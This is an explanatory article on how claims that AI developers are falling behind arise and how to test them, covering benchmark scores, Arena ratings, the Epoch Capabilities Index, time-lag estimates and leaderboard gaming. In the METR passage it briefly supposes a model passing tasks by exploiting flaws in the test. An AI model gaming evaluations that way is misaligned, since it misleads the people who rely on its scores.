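# Claims that AI developers are falling behind or becoming less safe: how they arise and how to test them

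## What does it mean to say that an AI developer is in decline?

People who say an AI developer is in decline mean that the company, or the country it works in, is falling behind its rivals or its own past record in what its models can do, its market position or how carefully it handles risk. Businesses use such claims to choose suppliers, and investors use them to decide where to put money. In the United States, the size of the lead over China has become a regular part of the debate over how fast AI development should go.

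The claims also contradict one another, often within weeks. On 13 August 2026, TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described Google as "playing catch-up in frontier AI". Seven weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, had the subtitle "Google is back as one of the top three labs in intelligence achieved". China "closes the technology gap with the US" in the headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story of 15 September, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) followed in October. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". Coverage of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that same year included both Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with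 disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) and Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, whose headline continues "and OpenAI is gaining ground on Anthropic".

These headlines need not conflict, because each leaves something unspecified. TechCentral's headline doesn't give the size of the "gap". In the headline about Google's return, "intelligence" means a score on one company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. "Closes" can mean that the gap is shrinking or that it has gone. China Daily puts the remaining gap at around 3 percent, while Tom's Hardware measures it in months, and the two figures can't be compared without knowing how fast the scores rise.

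### The developers and some terms

Eight developers come up again and again:

- OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude and the programming tool Claude Code.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse models.
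- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also appears in the press as SpaceXAI, makes Grok.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, upset stock markets around the world in January 2025 with its cheap R1 model.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, a Chinese start-up that also goes by the name Z.ai, makes the GLM models.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. It advances, so a developer can fall behind it even if its own models don't get worse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of China's leading developers release their best models this way and American companies mostly do not, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Two kinds of document matter for claims about safety. A safety framework is a developer's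 public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

### Four parts of a testable claim

A claim of decline can be tested once it specifies which developer is declining, on what measure, compared with whom or what, and since when. If any of these is missing, almost no evidence could count against the claim.

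Naming a company often doesn't make clear what is declining. Google has a research laboratory, a line of models and a cloud business that rents out computers, and one can improve while another declines. Birchtree's *How cooked is Gemini?*, a blog post from August 2026, quotes Max Kan's judgment that DeepMind is "no longer a frontier lab". The quote comes from a piece whose title describes Gemini as "cooked" and Google's cloud business as "cooking". Claims about countries are even harder to interpret, because a country's standing often depends on its single best model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index in July and, as ABC News reported, ninth by mid-September.

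The choice of measure causes the most confusion when people leave it unstated. According to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, researchers compare countries on five main dimensions: benchmark scores, computing power, talent, investment and adoption. A country can lead on one and trail on another, and companies can tune a model to do well on a benchmark. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that people keep describing China as catching up because they combine model capability with talent, electricity, data and adoption, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put its models behind. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian thinks this helps little while advanced chips remain scarce. Even if she is wrong about that, a lead in electricity and a lead in models are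 separate claims.

The same holds between two companies. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) compared Anthropic and OpenAI one measure at a time in late November. Their model scores were equal. Anthropic had the higher run rate, which is current revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $81 billion against about $70 billion. OpenAI had the slightly higher valuation, at $1.25 trillion against about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic also had larger commitments to pay for computing power, at $895 billion against $750 billion, but it is unclear whether that is a strength, since one investor will count them as capacity and another as debt.

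Accounts of the AI race tend to switch measures partway through. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described OpenAI as looking unstoppable through autumn 2025, before Google and then Anthropic took the lead, with OpenAI closing in again by late April. It based Google's lead on model performance and consumer market share, Anthropic's on revenue from business customers, and OpenAI's return on benchmarks and a coding tool. Someone who used one measure throughout might find fewer changes of leader.

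The choice of starting date can also determine whether a developer appears to be in decline. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) recalls that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index in February 2026, four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google had lost ground by August, but a comparison starting in August shows it regaining some by the end of September, when Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Birchtree claimed in August that Google had failed to release "any semblance of a frontier model in all of 2026", which leaves out Google's lead in February.

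Denials need the same four parts. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the idea that his company was losing ground, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). By then Google had missed the June date for its next large model, which it later dropped. Over the following months, Google shifted its public message from Gemini's capability to its lower cost. Pichai may well have had a case on cost, but his case was much weaker on the capability of the best available model.

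Wheatley's headline shows how a rewrite works. "OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic" could be about models, users or money, and the second half of the headline narrows it to revenue and losses. The figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 18 percent from $5.7 billion in the first, while Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 50 percent to $11.6 billion. Anthropic must therefore have taken in less than about $7.7 billion in the first quarter, and the headline becomes:

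> OpenAI's quarterly revenue went from more than 70 percent of Anthropic's in the first quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the second.

Anyone with both companies' accounts can check that sentence, and it would be false if OpenAI had grown faster than Anthropic between the two quarters. It is also a much smaller claim than the original. Wheatley adds that OpenAI told investors its growth had picked up after it launched new models in July, though the company gave no numbers. The run rates Parekh lists for November would put OpenAI at about 86 percent of Anthropic. That would fit "gaining ground", though a run rate and a quarter's actual revenue are different measures and OpenAI's figure is approximate.

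### Relative and absolute decline

A developer is in relative decline when it loses ground to others, possibly while still improving. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew by a billion dollars in a quarter in which the company fell further behind. Absolute decline means getting worse by one's own earlier measure. OpenAI also had some absolute decline, since its net loss grew and its operating margin fell further below zero.

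Suppose that developer A's best model scores 100 on a test and developer B's scores 80, and that a year later A's best model scores 150 and B's scores 140. A's score has risen by half, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 10. It would be correct to say that A is stronger than ever, and also that it is losing ground to B.

Sometimes even the direction of the relative change is open to dispute. If A's score had risen from 100 to 200 and B's from 80 to 170, the gap would have widened from 20 points to 30, but B's score would have risen from 80 percent of A's to 85 percent. A reporter could therefore write that B is falling behind or catching up, depending on whether they compared the scores by difference or by ratio.

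Market share is a relative measure, so a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean a loss of customers, though readers easily confuse the two. NDTV Profit's *Below 50%* reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell to 46.4 percent by the end of May 2026, below half for the first time. ChatGPT was still first, with more than 1.1 billion monthly users, against about 662 million for Gemini and nearly 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by that assistant's market share gives about 2.4 billion, so the shares appear to be fractions of all the assistants' monthly users added together. That total counts a person who uses two assistants twice, and Sensor Tower finds that people increasingly use several. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall because its users also took up other assistants, even if none of them left. Mint's *How OpenAI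 lost its AI crown* cites a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth, which means that its use was still growing, but more slowly.

A score can also change because the test has changed. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, adding many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 at the end of September to 57 on the new edition, by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*. The harder tasks may have exposed a real weakness in the Chinese models, but the models would already have had that weakness before the revision, and the new scores would be correcting an old estimate. Comparing scores over time requires using the same edition of the test.

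### Level, trend and forecast

Claims that an AI developer "is behind", "is falling behind" or "will lose" need different evidence. The first describes a level, which requires one measurement of each developer at the same date. The second describes a trend, which requires the same measure on at least two dates. The third is a forecast and needs a date by which it should come true. Until then, one can only examine its assumptions.

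The article behind the November headline about China contains all three. For the level, it gives scores on the revised Intelligence Index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. For the trend, Tom's Hardware starts with an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier in September. It then cites a report in which the research group Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and it judges that the gap has probably widened since. But Mozilla was estimating the lag of open-weight models in general and Epoch AI the lag of one model behind another, so the difference between their figures is not evidence that the gap changed. The forecast is the nine months in the headline. It depends on whether American limits on chips remain effective and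 whether American companies can stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither had been settled when the article appeared.

A developer can also be behind for a long time without falling further behind. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones. A developer that stays that far behind is improving as fast as the leader.

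Claims about safety divide in the same way, though the measure is harder to choose. Someone who calls a developer careless may mean that its safety framework has dropped a promise, that its system cards record more failures on some test, or that outsiders have reported more incidents. A company may weaken a promise in the same year that its models do better on the tests. Comparison with rivals also matters less for safety than for revenue, because the most careful company in an industry may still not be careful enough. Safety can also decline relative to what a developer's models can do, even if its safeguards improve every year, when the models' capabilities grow faster.

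### Declinism

Declinism is the habit of seeing one's own society or institutions as in decline. Writers trace it to Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome, published between 1776 and 1788, and Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* gave it its popular name in 1918. Americans have gone through waves of it, including alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and worry about Japan's rise some decades later. Psychologists attribute part of it to people's tendency to remember the past as better than it was. Calling AI headlines declinist doesn't show that they are wrong, because declinism is a disposition in the people who make a claim, and a person who always expects the worst will sometimes be right. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued similarly that the errors of earlier prophets of American decline do not show that the present ones are wrong. A history of false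 alarms is a good reason to distrust a claim that rests only on the speaker's word, but it doesn't justify ignoring one that comes with a measure and a date. Samuel Huntington, another political scientist and a critic of the declinists, thought that their warnings had helped prevent the decline they predicted. If he was right, some of the failed predictions are a sign that the warnings worked.

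## How is the distance between AI developers measured?

Published comparisons measure the distance between two AI developers in percentages, rating points, index points or months. Two models can look close on one scale and far apart on another, so it matters how analysts calculate each number and what they can safely conclude from it.

### Raw benchmark scores

The simplest measure is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. It is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the tasks and the model can check it. But the size of a gap depends on the test as well as on the models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model at 150 on Epoch's scale of general capability is expected to outscore a model at 140 by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (59 percent versus 39) and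 by 47 on ARC-AGI (72 percent versus 25).

Test scores also have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing scores 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in the test itself can keep even a perfect model below 100. Near either end, models that differ greatly in ability get similar scores. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. A trailing developer can then appear to catch up on an old test because the leader's score has no room left to rise.

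The measured distance also depends on the choice of tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own. Few tested mathematics and none tested long documents, so a different selection might have ranked the models differently.

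Indexes that average several benchmarks don't remove this problem, because someone has to choose the weights. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. He would rather call the index a measure of everyday usefulness than of intelligence. That seems fair, and a business choosing a supplier may prefer such a measure.

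### Arena ratings

The website Arena, earlier known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, compares models without an answer key. A visitor types in a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ratings work as they do in chess, where the Elo system gives a player who is d points ahead this chance of winning:

> P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the chance is 1/1.56, or 64 percent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 percent. A lead of 10 points gives only 51.4 percent, though it can be enough to change the order of the leaderboard. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same curve but estimates all the ratings together from the full record of votes.

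The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a "percentage gap" between them is meaningless. A rating of 1,500 is 7 percent higher than one of 1,400. If the site's operators subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two would become 500 and 400, and the first would be 25 percent higher, but the stronger model would still win 64 percent of the votes. Like the Celsius scale, the rating scale has no natural zero. Readers therefore can't interpret China Daily's gap of around 3 percent without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it is 3 percent of an Arena rating of 1,500, the gap is 45 points, and the better model wins 56 percent of the votes.

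Votes also measure what visitors like about the answers to their own questions. A wrong answer in a pleasant tone can win, and few visitors can judge a long proof or a large program.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version, a model of ability θ has this chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ:

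> p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27 percent when ability is one unit below. The Elo curve has the same shape, with an opponent in place of the task, and 100 Elo points correspond to 0.58 units of ability.

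The method can compare two models that nobody has run on the same test, as long as a third model has been run on both tests. Suppose that all the tasks within a test are equally hard. Model A scores 73 percent on test X, model B scores 50 percent on test Y, and model C scores 50 percent on X and 27 percent on Y. A score of 50 percent means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, 73 percent means that it is one unit higher, and 27 percent means that it is one unit lower. The scores on X therefore put A one unit above C, and the scores on Y put B one unit above C. A and B are equally able, even though A's raw score is 23 points higher.

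### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

> expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. If every slope were 1, this would be the one-parameter formula. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, which is why the same ten points moved their scores by such different amounts.

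Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The published ECI is the mean of that range, with a 90 percent interval. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI, because scores near the ends are weak evidence of ability. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power.

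Like Elo ratings, the scale has no natural zero, and it has no natural unit either. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-4 is at about 126 in its September 2026 scores. GPT-5 is thus 66 percent above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19 percent above it on the second. Only differences between scores can be compared. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

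The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. Their formula predicted most scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A customer who only wants help with programming could reasonably ignore a small ECI gap between a Claude model and a Gemini model.

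Even so, the ECI is the best of these measures for comparing developers over several years, because it links old tests to new ones and accounts for their difficulty. It is less useful for ranking two models a point apart, because their intervals usually overlap.

### From points to months

Most people find index points hard to interpret, so analysts often convert a gap into a time lag, the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. This lag is hard to measure exactly because developers release models weeks or months apart, and the leader has rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score.

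Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It has an ECI of 151.0 on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The table shows how much its measured lag on the day of its release depends on which of three rules is used.

| Rule | Point of comparison on the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest leader model above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Nearest leader model below | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
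| Fitted trend line | the line passes 151.0 at the end of August 2025 | 7.6 months |

Measuring from the leader's nearest higher-scoring model gives a low estimate of the lag, because the leader had already passed the follower's level by then. Measuring from the nearest lower-scoring model gives a high estimate, because the leader hadn't quite reached that level. A trend line smooths out the releases and gives a date for any score. Here it gives a longer lag than either model does, because GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the line when it came out.

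scaling01 prefers trend lines, fitted to the followers as well as the leaders, because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. He concedes that they hide sudden breaks in a trend, and he also reports the pair of neighbouring models. That pair has a practical advantage. His preliminary ECI for Kimi K3 was 155.5 and Epoch later arrived at 157.3, but the neighbours were the same, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months stayed the same too.

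The choice of index can affect the measured lag more than the choice of rule. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Intelligence Index. By this rule, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. On Epoch's September scores, the same rule matches it to Gemini 3 Pro and gives a lag of 6.9 months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2's hacking skill with that of earlier closed models and put it 4 to 7 months behind, depending on the type of test.

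Another method measures the lag on individual benchmarks instead of using an index. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the people who run WeirdML, takes 17 benchmarks and sets a series of score thresholds on each, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The results are easy to follow, but lucky scores tend to set the dates, which favours whichever side has more models in the test.

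All these are backward lags, which measure how old the leader's matching model is. A forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. For Kimi K3, scaling01's trend lines gave a backward lag of about six months, and a forward lag of eleven months for Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both figures could be right, and a headline with only "months behind" could mean either.

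### Why Epoch's eight points make four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had been on average 8 ECI points, or four months, behind the frontier. Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was about 15. At those rates, 8 points takes 6.9 or 6.4 months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

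Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was "not significantly better". It drew many random samples from its benchmark scores, with repetition, and recalculated every ECI for each sample. Epoch counted the open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, even if the frontier model came out ahead in the other 95 percent.

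Epoch AI notes that without this allowance, when the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag would have grown to six months. The small remaining difference from 6.4 or 6.9 months is expected from comparing actual releases instead of dividing by an average speed. Epoch AI counts from when a better frontier model appears, so even the strict version uses the nearest leader model above, the rule that gave the lowest figure for Kimi K2.6.

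By a rough calculation, the allowance reduces Kimi K2.6's lag from 5.0 months to 4.3. If the intervals in Epoch's September scores are treated as independent and normally distributed, Kimi K2.6 has about a 9 percent chance of being better than Gemini 3 Pro and less than a 1 percent chance of being better than GPT-5.2 Pro. Under the 5 percent rule, it has caught up with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, so its lag runs from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

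The rule is legitimate, and Epoch explains it at the foot of the page, but it makes the measured lag depend on how noisy the scores are. With noisier scores, an open model will "plausibly" match more frontier models, so the lag between the same models looks shorter. Six to seven months is the better answer to the ordinary question of how long ago the frontier was at this level, and four months is closer to a lower bound.

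Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. Its earlier analysis, from October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag has grown, since the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over five months. Epoch's later results on narrower tests are closer to the longer estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills in October 2026 and of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

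### What moves a ranking when the models stay the same

A model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of puzzle-like games that a model must work out without instructions. That score used the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the foundation scored the same model at 99.9 percent on another harness, which had features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The standard score is the right one to compare with other companies' models, since they use the same harness. The higher score may be closer to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own software. Comparing one developer's standard score with another's tailored score would be an error, because a 37-point difference could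 reverse the models' ranking.

Smaller differences in set-up also affect the measured gap. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* cited two sets of results on the related test ARC-AGI-2. CAISI, the US government's testing body, measured GPT-5.5 at 79 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46, while ARC Prize measured GPT-5.5 at 85. Combining DeepSeek's score from CAISI with GPT-5.5's from ARC Prize would widen the gap from 33 points to 39. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores slightly.

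Revising an index also changes its scores, as happened with the Intelligence Index in October. An earlier revision, in September 2026, lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 61 to 53. ECI scores change even without a formal new version, because Epoch recalculates all of them when new results come in. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by 156.6 to 156.1 in Epoch AI's May data but trailed it by 154.6 to 156.5 in the September data. The uncertainty intervals are several points wide in both datasets, so neither ranking was secure.

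The scoring rule can also affect the result. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. In June 2026, it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the model's attempts, and it did not regard the figures as robust. A hypothetical model might pass 60 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate would be 60 percent if those 10 count as passes, 50 percent if they count as failures and 56 percent if the tester leaves them out.

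Finally, outsiders can't score models they don't have access to. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, and Epoch had no ECI for it. scaling01 estimated its ECI at about 161 by converting a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model on general release at the time, has an ECI of about 159. Anthropic's employees had had access to some version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so measuring a lag from that date instead of the announcement changes it by six weeks. Rankings of released models compare what customers can buy, so they may understate the lead of a company that holds back its best model.

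### Contamination and gaming

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to a known test without copying the answers. Either way, the score rises more than the ability it is meant to measure.

One way to check whether developers tune their models to public tests is to compare results on those tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't download. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Open developers tuning their models more heavily to public tests would produce this difference, but problems with the private tests could also contribute to it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC Prize has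 to send its questions to the companies whose models it tests. Both arrangements could raise the scores of closed models and make the private gap look larger than it is.

The best-documented case of gaming concerns the Arena. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard, but Arena's visitors had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the released version to the site and promised new rules. The released version does much less well on the ECI, which draws on tests with right answers. Epoch AI scores it at 133, more than 11 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released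 a week earlier.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in a single month. An undisclosed Arena policy let a few favoured developers test variants privately and publish only the one they liked best. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. Their complaint began with the treatment of one of those models.

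The study also found that a few companies received far more data than others. Google's models received about 19 percent of the Arena's data and OpenAI's about 20 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 percent. This imbalance matters because developers can train on the prompts and votes. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which is the 112 percent gain reported in the paper's summary. The effect is large, but the experiment measured it on ArenaHard, not on the live site, and a mix with 70 percent Arena data is an extreme case.

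"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Since each model's rating depends on its opponents, removing many opponents can make the remaining ratings less reliable.

The operators rejected the study's conclusions. According to The Decoder, they said the rankings reflect "millions of fresh, real human preferences" and that it is good if testing helps developers satisfy those preferences. They also said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this missed the point, because a company could still submit dozens of variants, keep the best one and hide the others.

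The sharpest technical dispute was over how much that helps. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, says the study's simulation shows a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. It objects that the simulation draws the variants' ratings from a bell curve and that the result depends entirely on the curve's width. In the note's own simulation of 50 identical submissions, the differences were negligible. The arithmetic supports the objection. The best of 20 random draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of more than 50. Luck in the voting alone is unlikely to produce that much variation once each variant has thousands of votes.

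But companies don't submit 20 identical models. If the variants really differ in how much voters like them, their scores can spread widely and choosing the best can bring a real gain. Arena replied that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because new votes keep coming in after release. New votes do remove luck, but a company that used 27 private trials to find out what voters prefer keeps its advantage over a rival with one attempt. On that point Singh and colleagues have the better case, even if 100 points is too high.

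The rules have since become stricter. After the study, Arena promised to state that every developer may test variants before release and to mark retired models. If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score is "provisional" until the model receives another 2,000 votes. Since September 2025, LMArena (2025) has recorded changes to its ranking method in a public log. By mid-2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer had to confirm in writing that the model it tested was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also removes a model if the developer hasn't made it available within two weeks of the score.

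Those rules would probably have stopped the Llama 4 entry. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules on private testing, with a ban on withdrawing any score and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time. Readers can learn from a provisional label that a score may fall, but not how many attempts the company needed or how the other variants did.

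## What became of the companies said to be falling behind?

Most of the well-known claims that an AI company was falling behind were partly right at the time. Most of the large companies later recovered, several within a year. Most of the smaller ones did not, and they get less attention because there were few comebacks to write about.

The table compares eight claims with later data. Outcomes measured by a company's best model use ECI scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, except for Apple, which has no ECI score, and xAI's return, which is based on the Intelligence Index.

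| Claim | When made | Measure | What followed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google is behind OpenAI | From November 2022 | Best model | Gemini 2.5 Pro led the ECI in late March 2025 | 28 months |
| OpenAI's lead has largely vanished | October 2024 | Benchmark scores | OpenAI led the ECI until Google overtook it | 5 months |
| Meta is falling behind | Mid-2025 | Best model | Muse Spark came within 4 months of the frontier | About 10 months |
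| Apple is nowhere near the cutting edge | Mid-2025 | Models and products | Apple turned to Google's models | No return |
| OpenAI has fallen behind Google | December 2025 | Best model | GPT-5.2 drew level with Gemini 3 Pro | Under 2 weeks |
| OpenAI is missing its targets | April 2026 | Revenue and users | Revenue rose by about half in the third quarter | 5 months |
| xAI is stuck in the second tier | Until August 2026 | Best model | Grok 4.6 drew level with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 months after Grok 4.3 |
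| OpenAI is falling further behind Anthropic | August 2026 | Revenue | Fast growth to September, then a reported standstill | 1 to 3 months |

### Google after ChatGPT

In *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, Bergen and Purnell (2025) recalled that in the three years since ChatGPT appeared, analysts, a Google engineer and the company's former chief executive had all said Google was behind. "Not anymore," they added, a week after the release of Gemini 3. They were right about the best available model, as Gemini 3 Pro topped the Arena's leaderboard and scored about three points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the ECI.

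Before that verdict, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already taken first place on the ECI in late March 2025, about two points above OpenAI's o1, and kept it for three weeks. When Google updated the model in June, it trailed OpenAI's o3 by less than one point, which is less than a month of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier. GPT-5 then widened the gap to almost four points in August. Google was far "behind" in 2023, but in June 2025 the same word described a gap too small to measure reliably.

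Google was further behind in use than in test scores. Stratechery's mid-2025 assessment of the largest American technology companies, *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, rated Google's infrastructure and data the best of the five but its model only "good". It noted that people seemed to use Gemini much less than its scores suggested. Bergen and Purnell reported that Gemini's app had 73 million downloads in October 2025, against 93 million for ChatGPT's. Google's cloud business was growing by 34 percent a year but was still third, behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. "Not anymore" was therefore true of Google's models in November 2025, but not of its user numbers or cloud revenue. Even for models it was true for less than a year, since reporters were again describing Google as behind by August 2026.

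### OpenAI's lead in 2024

*OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 15 October 2024) cited *State of AI*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The review found that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks. ECI scores support this finding. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scores 129.3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June of that year, scores 130.

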